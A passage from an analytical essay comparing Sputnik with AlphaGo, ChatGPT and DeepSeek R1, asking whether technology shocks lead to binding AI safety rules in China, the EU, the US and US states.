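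The press soon learned of the report's contents, which added to the pressure for action. In February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run military space projects and other advanced research. In July Congress passed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA. The National Defense Education Act followed in September and funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

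DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957), a National Archives teaching page, attributes both acts to the growing technological competition with the Soviet Union. This is a fair account of their timing, but members of Congress had been working on federal aid for students before the launch. As in Kingdon's theory of policy windows, Sputnik helped them pass a proposal that already had supporters.

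### How a real demonstration led to a false missile gap

Sputnik and the ICBM test proved that the Soviet Union could build a long-range rocket, but not how many it had built or would build. American politicians spent the next three years arguing over a "missile gap" that did not exist.

In *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, former State Department intelligence official Greg Thielmann traces how US intelligence overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs. In late 1957 the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 100 by 1960, and Air Force intelligence projected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36, but the Soviet Union actually had two. The United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union did.

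US estimates of the Soviet missile force were too high partly because analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and politicians compared that number with what the United States planned to deploy. The Defense Department did not begin to use estimates of what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960. Incentives on both sides made the error worse. Khrushchev exaggerated the size of his missile force, and when his son asked him why at the time, he explained that what mattered was "that Americans believed in our power". In the United States, high estimates strengthened the Air Force's case for more missiles and gave Democrats an issue for the 1960 election. John F. Kennedy said during his campaign that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

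The rocket that launched Sputnik was also a poor guide to the size of the Soviet missile force. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers able to hit the United States (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They concluded that the rocket, the first Soviet ICBM, was powerful and reliable but probably too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to wait for a smaller model.

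Better evidence took years to arrive. An intelligence working group concluded in April 1960 that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site. The first successful American spy satellite mission followed in August, but only a mission in late 1961 proved definitively that no missiles were hidden in unexplored parts of Siberia, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Even then, Air Force intelligence dissented from the new estimate and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers.

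In a recording held by the JFK Library, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later called the missile gap a myth that had done great harm. It is hard to say how much of the American build-up the myth caused. Some of the spending corrected real weaknesses, such as the exposed bombers, and the United States kept adding missiles after the myth had collapsed, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. But the supposed gap gave supporters of a larger force a strong argument when Washington was deciding how much to build.

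### From free overflight to the Outer Space Treaty

Sputnik also helped the United States, though few people noticed. Eisenhower wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from space, but nobody had settled whether a satellite could legally cross another country's territory. Sputnik flew over almost every country on Earth, and none protested. According to a NASA history, Quarles told Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of international space. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Such satellites later disproved the missile gap, and governments came to rely on them to verify arms control.

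Negotiations over weapons in space moved more slowly. In January 1957, before Sputnik, the United States had suggested international inspection of space launches. A year later Eisenhower proposed that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes. The Soviet government linked the idea to the removal of American bases abroad, which the United States would not accept.

On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb, code-named Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion demonstrated the danger of such tests by trapping radiation around the Earth and damaging several satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. The Soviet Union carried out its own high-altitude tests that autumn. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited such explosions in 1963, but a country could still keep an unexploded bomb in orbit. In October 1963, the UN General Assembly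 called on all states not to do so, and the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, made this a binding duty.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans countries from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The superpowers gave up little by agreeing, since missiles on the ground could reach their targets faster and were easier to control. They also kept their spy satellites. The treaty allows visits to bases on the Moon but not inspections of satellites in orbit, so countries rely mostly on their own intelligence to check compliance.

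Sputnik contributed to the treaty by making space an urgent subject and setting the precedent for overflight, though an American satellite would have raised the same legal questions within months. The ban on orbiting bombs resulted more from the 1962 tests, better relations after the Cuban missile crisis, and the bombs' low military value.

In 2026 several German news outlets reported that Russia intended to launch a satellite armed with a nuclear weapon, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. NATO officials have not publicly confirmed the reports, and Russia denied similar American claims in 2024. Launching such a satellite would violate the treaty, but other countries would have no right to inspect it.

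### Anti-satellite tests and the debris they leave

The Outer Space Treaty does not clearly prohibit conventional weapons (Los Angeles Times, *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing*, 2026). Countries have therefore been free to test direct-ascent anti-satellite weapons, which are missiles launched directly at a satellite from the ground, a ship or an aircraft.

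In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a ground-launched missile. The collision created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a brief by the space security nonprofit Secure World Foundation. Each piece moves fast enough to wreck another satellite, and nobody has a way to clear them. Debris at lower altitudes falls back sooner because the thin air there slows it.

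The United States destroyed a failing spy satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor in February 2008. Officials said they wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground, but the interception also showed that the United States could destroy a satellite, as China had done. India destroyed a satellite in March 2019. Both targets were in low orbits, so most of the debris soon burned up.

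In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapon test, creating about 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The debris endangered the seven people on the International Space Station, including two Russians, as SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* notes.

In April 2022, five months after Russia's test, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The Commerce Department's statement on the pledge cited both the Chinese and the Russian tests. But the pledge formalised an implicit American policy dating from 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Carnegie Endowment adds that the United States depends heavily on satellites and had stated no plan since the Cold War to field such a weapon. The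 pledge also allows the United States to develop one and to test it without hitting anything. Russia's test seems to have been the occasion for a pledge that required Washington to give up little.

On 7 December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a non-binding resolution calling on countries to commit not to conduct such tests. Of the four countries that had shown they could destroy satellites this way, only the United States voted in favour. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

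By October 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct ascent antisatellite missile tests*. Most of them had no anti-satellite missile to test. No country appears to have destroyed a satellite in a missile test since Russia did in 2021, but it is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by a promise made under Biden. An executive order of December 2025 put more emphasis on the Space Force's ability to attack as well as defend, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Order Underlines Space Force’s Counterspace Mission*.

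Military competition has moved to weapons that the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2026 the United States confirmed for the first time that it had weapons in orbit. In late October China tested an orbital weapon that could strike another satellite, anonymous sources told Reuters (*China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, The Straits Times). Two of them said the test left no dangerous debris field. Asked about the test, Trump said the United States was leading in space and was testing many things there too.

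### Why shared harm did not produce a treaty

Debris gives every country with satellites a reason to avoid destructive tests, and outsiders can detect the debris and usually trace it to the country responsible. Similar conditions led to the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. But only one way of attacking satellites creates debris, and a country can give it up and still attack them by other means. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* found that countries at war were using only non-destructive methods against satellites, such as jamming their signals.

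A broader treaty would have to define a space weapon. In 2022 a Chinese satellite towed a dead Chinese satellite out of its orbit, and a spacecraft that can do this could also disable a working satellite. Observers can track a satellite's movements but can't be sure of its purpose.

The major powers also want to limit different things. China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in orbit. The United States rejects it because it would not adequately cover ground-launched missiles and nobody could effectively verify it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space as ‘Warfighting Domain’*. Washington has preferred rules about behaviour, such as the testing pledge. Pakistan objects that voluntary measures cannot substitute for binding duties, according to Arab News' *Pakistan calls for legally binding treaty to prevent arms race*. A UN working group is considering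 both voluntary and binding measures and is due to make recommendations in 2028.

### What followed the original Sputnik moment

The table shows how long after Sputnik each main measure came. The later ones also had other causes.

| Measure | Time after Sputnik | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA, February 1958 | 4 months | Created a military research agency |
| National Aeronautics and Space Act, July 1958 | 10 months | Created NASA |
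| National Defense Education Act, September 1958 | 11 months | Funded students and teaching |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 5 years 10 months | Banned nuclear explosions in space |
| UN resolution on weapons in orbit, October 1963 | 6 years | Called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit |
| Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | 9 years 4 months | Made that limit binding |

Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had two new agencies and a new education programme, none of which restricted what either superpower could build. Binding limits came much later, after a separate event had demonstrated the danger. The early spending helped arms control indirectly. From 1959 ARPA ran Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the United States launched the first Vela satellites shortly after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect.

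Sputnik is a precedent for new funding and institutions, but a poor one for a quick safety law. Comparing an AI release to Sputnik is also a reason to ask what the release has proved. In 1957 Americans were right that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but for years they overestimated how many missiles would follow.

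## AlphaGo and ChatGPT, 2016 to 2024

Commentators have often called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment. Google's subsidiary DeepMind built the program to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee writes that more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player. Beijing blocked live coverage of that match, according to Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017). On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

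### Did AlphaGo cause the 2017 plan?

The most direct evidence comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, they told the New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. But the match against Ke Jie is very unlikely to have started the work. The State Council completed the plan on 8 July, six weeks after his last game, and a document that needs the agreement of many ministries takes longer than that.

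Parts of the plan had also appeared the year before. The computer scientist Pan Yunhe had urged China to launch an "AI 2.0" programme with five research directions: big-data intelligence, crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence (combining text, images and sound), hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), Pan gave AlphaGo as one reason, alongside the spread of sensors and the needs of Chinese cities and factories. All five directions are among the plan's priority technologies, according to the summary in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Pan later headed the committee that advised on carrying out the plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

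Pan's article appeared after the first match, so AlphaGo could still have influenced him. But the government had already included AI in its 2015 Internet Plus initiative, according to the NZ Herald. Creemers and colleagues attribute the 2017 plan to China's tradition of central planning and the science ministry's wish to stay relevant, and don't mention AlphaGo. The Go matches probably raised the priority of a plan that officials would have written anyway.

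The result was mostly more investment. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan. The plan also called for laws and ethical norms, but China regulated AI very little until 2020. As after Sputnik, investment grew quickly without binding limits.

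### China's rules before ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Binding law followed in both China and the European Union, which makes ChatGPT a better test than AlphaGo of whether a foreign company's demonstration leads to safety rules. However, regulators in both places had started working on AI rules before ChatGPT's release.

China's earliest binding AI rules grew out of worries about online content. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces them to the news app Toutiao, whose algorithms chose which stories users saw when the Communist Party wanted to control that choice, and to a craze for face-swapping videos. Regulations on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Regulations on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) were finalized on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT was released.

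The deep synthesis rules already covered most of what ChatGPT does, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, found them inadequate. It had written them with faked videos in mind, and labels that warn viewers about fake videos are less useful for a chatbot's text. The rules also didn't cover services that run offline. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a new draft for comment. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes ChatGPT and the public interest that followed as the clear "spark" for the draft.

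Chinese officials saw ChatGPT as a demonstration of both power and danger. It showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, after many in the party had believed for years that they had caught up. It also produced text that no censor had approved, and by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer it on their platforms. The danger officials saw was mainly political and had little to do with the loss of control or the biological weapons that worry Western safety researchers.

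### How the final Chinese rules differed from the draft

The CAC took comments until 10 May and published the final version, the Interim Measures, in July. They took effect on 15 August 2023. The table compares the draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), with the final text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
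|---|---|---|
| Research | Art. 2 covers developing and using generative AI as well as offering it to the public | Art. 2 exempts work that developers do not offer to the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: output must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4: providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Art. 7: providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Art. 7: providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
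| Security assessment | Art. 6: before any service to the public | Art. 17: only for services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Art. 9: users give their real identity | No such article |
| Users' data | Art. 11: no profiling of users | Art. 11: no ban on profiling, but no unnecessary collection |
| Overreliance | Art. 10: providers guard all users against it | Art. 10: providers guard minors against it |
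| Forbidden output | Art. 15: providers retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Art. 14: providers act promptly and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Trade secrets | No protection during inspections | Art. 19: officials must keep them confidential |
| Foreign services | No separate article | Art. 20: the authorities can block services from abroad that break the rules |
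| Fines | Art. 20: up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | Art. 21: no fine of its own |
| Support for industry | Art. 3: general encouragement | Arts. 3, 5 and 6: also computing resources, public training data and chips |

The change on accuracy mattered most. Together, Articles 4 and 15 of the draft would have required a company whose chatbot made a factual error to retrain it within three months so that the error did not recur. All large language models make such errors, so no company could have complied. Some other changes mattered less than they appear to. The final version dropped a fine of about $14,000, but regulators can still suspend a service or punish it under other laws. Users of AI-generated content still had to register under their real names because the deep synthesis rules require it. The final version's exemption for research may only have spelled out what the draft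 already meant, since the Chinese text of the draft's Article 2 can be read as covering only development for public services.

The Interim Measures were stricter than the draft in some respects. They required providers to report illegal output, sign service agreements with registered users and avoid collecting unnecessary personal information, and they gave the authorities the power to block foreign services. They also kept the draft's core political requirements, that providers uphold "Core Socialist Values" and remain responsible for what their models produce.

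### Did fear of lagging soften the rules?

Singer and Sheehan argue that it did. Chinese scholars held meetings and published detailed objections to the draft, and Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, quietly lobbied for changes. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, titled her analysis with a party phrase meaning that failure to develop is the greatest threat to security. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but seven bodies signed the final version. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, signed second, and in China the order of signatures reflects influence.

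The text supports this explanation better for some articles than for others. The passages on chips, computing and shared training data would help an industry catch up, as would the exemption for research. Fortune (2023) reports that technology developed for use in other countries was also exempt. But the rule on truthful output had to be dropped whether China was ahead or behind, because OpenAI couldn't have met it either.

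China had other reasons to favour growth in 2023. Its economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. US chip controls imposed in October 2022 appeared to threaten Chinese AI development, although their effect was modest at first. Crowds had also protested against the pandemic lockdowns. The Carnegie Endowment paper lists all of these alongside ChatGPT, and the two texts do not distinguish fear of American AI from the wish for jobs and growth.

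The softer rules were still binding, and companies wanted them. Alibaba and Baidu had not yet opened their chatbots to the general public when the Interim Measures appeared, and experts quoted by Fortune believed they were waiting for the final rules. A registration system gave companies a lawful way to launch, and the CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a broader national AI law, but then put it off in favour of smaller changes to existing rules.

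### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It also required that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot. It placed no duties on the maker of a model without a particular intended use. If a recruitment firm built a screening tool on someone else's language model, the legal burden would have fallen on the firm, which might know little about how the model was trained.

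National governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT's release. Slovenia raised the subject of general-purpose systems in late 2021, while it chaired the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate. France proposed duties for these systems in 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, but ambassadors had settled the text in November, before ChatGPT's release. The text would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to later rules.

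ChatGPT had more effect on the European Parliament, which had not yet agreed its position. In February 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, cited ChatGPT as a reason for solid rules. In April twelve members of the Parliament working on the AI Act wrote in an open letter that AI was advancing faster than policymakers had expected, and promised rules designed for powerful general-purpose models. The Parliament adopted its text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28. The text covered "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their makers had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy before putting them on the market. Makers of generative models also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

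Negotiations then stalled on 10 November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish information about their models and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risks lay in how people used AI, not in the technology. The 2021 proposal had followed the same reasoning.

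France had a promising developer in Mistral, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies lobbied against the Parliament's rules. This was the jeopardy argument on behalf of firms trying to catch up. After the deal, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Italy fits this pattern less well because it had no comparable company, and its data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT for about a month that spring.

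The compromise of 8 December 2023 kept binding duties but concentrated them on the largest models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. France, Germany and Italy obtained codes of practice as a way to show compliance, and the Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties. But the three countries did not get self-regulation, because the Act provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

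### Pledges and a reporting duty in the United States

ChatGPT was an American success, not a rival's, so the United States serves mainly as a comparison. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models inside and outside the company before release, protect the models' parameters from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The document named GPT-4, Claude 2 and others as the current frontier, and its promises about particular models applied only to more powerful ones, so no company had to test or withdraw anything it was already selling.

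President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made a small part of the voluntary July pledges mandatory. It instructed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows fines or prison for wilful refusal to provide information.

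The reporting duty was narrow, however. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. No general-purpose model was then publicly known to have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, though a company planning to cross it had to report. A company also had to report alarming test results to the government, but the order did not stop it from releasing the model.

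The order was also easy to undo. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later he ordered a review of the policies adopted under it in the name of American leadership in AI. His party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The decision therefore had partisan as well as competitive motives, and no single foreign release explains it. The Chinese and European rules were harder to remove. Repealing the EU's rules would require a vote in the Parliament and the agreement of most governments.

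### Do places without a leading developer regulate more readily?

The table answers the four questions from the first section for each jurisdiction.

| Question | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the measure in progress? | Rules on AI-generated content were complete, but a new draft followed | Yes, including text on general-purpose systems | Only voluntary guidance |
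| Did decision-makers cite the demonstration? | Not in either official text | Yes, the commissioner did by name | The July pledges named GPT-4 and its competitors |
| What changed? | New duties on training data, which the final text softened | Duties on model makers, whatever the use | A reporting duty for the largest models |
| How long after ChatGPT? | 8½ months to entry into force | 12 months to the compromise, 20 to entry into force | 11 months to the order |

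At first sight, the three cases suggest that governments regulate more readily when the leading developers are abroad. The country with the best models regulated the least. The EU could regulate knowing that most of the cost would fall on American companies, and within the EU, France and Germany resisted most strongly because they hoped to have leading developers of their own.

Falling behind in AI does not always lead a government to adopt binding rules. China issued its first binding AI rules in 2021 and 2022, when its companies led the world in facial recognition and the party felt confident, and it loosened its approach after ChatGPT showed that it was behind. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing repeatedly tightens control when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels weak. This pattern is suggestive at best, because they identified the periods of strength and weakness in hindsight,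 and economic growth rose and fell along with confidence in technology. Japan, which had no leading developer, relied on voluntary guidelines through 2024.

France and China both had developers that were behind but had a real chance of catching up, a factor the simple version of the idea leaves out. Both governments tried to spare these developers from strict rules. A country with no such hopes has less to lose from a strict rule, and even less if the rule mainly burdens foreign companies. China's final text fits this pattern, since it eased the duties on domestic developers and added a power to block foreign services.

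The progress of existing legislation explains the timing of binding rules better than which country had the best models. China had regulations it could extend and the EU was already negotiating a bill, while the United States had no comparable bill close to passage and used the Defense Production Act of 1950. But pending bills did not always become law. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022 and proposed duties for general-purpose systems after ChatGPT's release, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

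Domestic aims explain much of what the rules contain. China's requirements on political content date from before ChatGPT and changed little when the rules were softened. The EU's copyright provisions responded to complaints from European publishers and artists, who would have objected to a European chatbot too. Neither China nor the EU made its rules depend on what a rival country did, so neither had to solve the verification problem that delayed the test ban for years.

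## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 in American and European policy, 2025 and 2026

AlphaGo and ChatGPT were Western successes that China had to respond to. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, put the United States in the same position, although American companies still had the strongest models both times.

### What DeepSeek R1 showed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download its parameters. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes R1 as a high-performing model built for a small fraction of what OpenAI spent, despite American limits on chip exports.

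The $5.6 million cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, alarmed investors. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, compares this with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It adds that DeepSeek spent far more in total, including hardware, staff and experiments.

The markets took a week to react. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which wiped about $600 billion off its value, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion that day. Investors feared that good models would need fewer chips than expected and that American companies faced stronger competition.

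Trump said the same day that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industries, which needed to focus on competing to win. He also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. He was addressing companies and did not ask Congress for anything. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm had campaigned against California's SB 1047, had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

Both think tanks rejected that label. CSIS pointed out that the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and published a model that American companies could build on. RUSI added that Western developers already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply them with more computing power. It would reserve the label for a moment when China overtook the United States, perhaps through a different type of AI. China might also gain an advantage by using AI more widely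 in its economy, but Americans would notice that only slowly.

The comparison between R1 and Sputnik is a better warning about how people react to a surprise than its critics think. They were right that R1 did not put China ahead, but Sputnik didn't show that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles either, and Americans spent years overestimating how many missiles it had.

The two commentaries also differed on export controls. CSIS favored targeted controls over blanket ones because Chinese companies had found ways around the chip shortage. RUSI argued that it was too early to judge the controls, because DeepSeek had bought its chips before the United States restricted that type in October 2023. Neither commentary treated R1 as a reason to drop safety rules.

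### What the new administration had already decided

Trump set the direction of American AI policy before most politicians had heard of DeepSeek. He revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight on the day R1 came out, a week before the market fell. On 21 January he announced Stargate, a private venture that planned to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, and on 23 January he ordered his officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days.

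The Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 came two weeks after the market shock over R1. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries, including China, supported. The declaration was not binding, so their refusal lifted no obligations. France had also broadened the summit's agenda from safety to investment well before R1. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests a change of emphasis but can't be traced to R1.

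*Winning the Race*, the American plan published on 23 July 2025, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money, and to remove regulations that slowed AI down. It also included some safety measures, such as government tests of whether frontier models could help build weapons, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA by institutions that receive federal research money.

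R1's influence is easiest to see in the plan's support for American open-weight models. Before R1, many in Washington worried that such models gave American technology away to China. Once a Chinese company had released one of the best open-weight models, officials had a reason to want an American alternative. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would also examine Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. These passages concern competition, however, and did not change any American developer's obligations to the public.

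### The vote on state AI laws

The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws tested the China argument in Congress. The House had passed it as part of Trump's budget bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium. Many opponents wanted to protect state laws on children's safety, artists' rights and consumer protection, and their objections had little to do with whether China was catching up. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, fresh fear of Chinese AI was not enough to save the proposal, though the vote came less than six months after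 R1.

Trump then tried to achieve much of the same thing without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, justified a single national policy partly by citing a race with adversaries for AI supremacy. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

The order could not cancel state laws. The administration had tried to override them through this order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But federal pressure could still affect pending bills. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish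 safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Colorado also weakened its AI law. In May 2026, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending, the governor signed a replacement that relied mainly on notices to the public and dropped many testing requirements. The state had already delayed the original law over compliance costs, so Chinese competition is at most one of several explanations. Other states kept passing AI laws. The trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the group had asked for a veto.

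The administration did not apply the race argument consistently to China. In December 2025, the month of Trump's order, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, Lau and colleagues report, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped. If the aim was to stay ahead of China, it is odd that officials attacked state safety rules while approving chips that Chinese developers badly needed. They argued that the sales would make China depend on American technology.

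### California and New York legislate anyway

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

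Opponents, like Andreessen, made comparisons with the space race. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 that the United States would have struggled to win that race if state rules had held back California's aerospace industry. It asked him to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, argued that safety and innovation were compatible. The law reflects this argument by sparing smaller developers most of the duties and planning a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Newsom said the law would protect the public while the industry continued to thrive.

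SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It requires companies to disclose how they test their models but sets no standard that models must meet before release. The jeopardy argument is weak against such a law, because writing and publishing a safety plan hardly delays a developer that already has one. Fear of China may have contributed to the lighter design, but R1 did not start the softening. That began with the 2024 veto, after which Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener introduced SB 53 in early January 2025, before R1, and added the main duties on developers that July.

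New York's RAISE Act is better evidence of R1's influence on legislative text. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these, meaning trained on their outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This threshold was just under the widely quoted cost of DeepSeek's V3. The sponsors had introduced the bill in March, when DeepSeek was the obvious example of a cheap model and OpenAI suspected it of distillation. The distillation clause may well have been a response to DeepSeek, and it would have extended a safety rule to more developers.

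An Andreessen Horowitz partner attacked the bill, saying it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that time to set up guardrails was running out as the technology advanced. The other sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, said he had designed the bill to spare start-ups and academic researchers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state laws, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law. They removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.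 Hochul said it created a common standard with California while the federal government lagged behind. Both laws passed, though the race argument and the industry's lobbying may have helped weaken them.

### Europe reduces some duties and delays others

On 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems sue for damages. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm.

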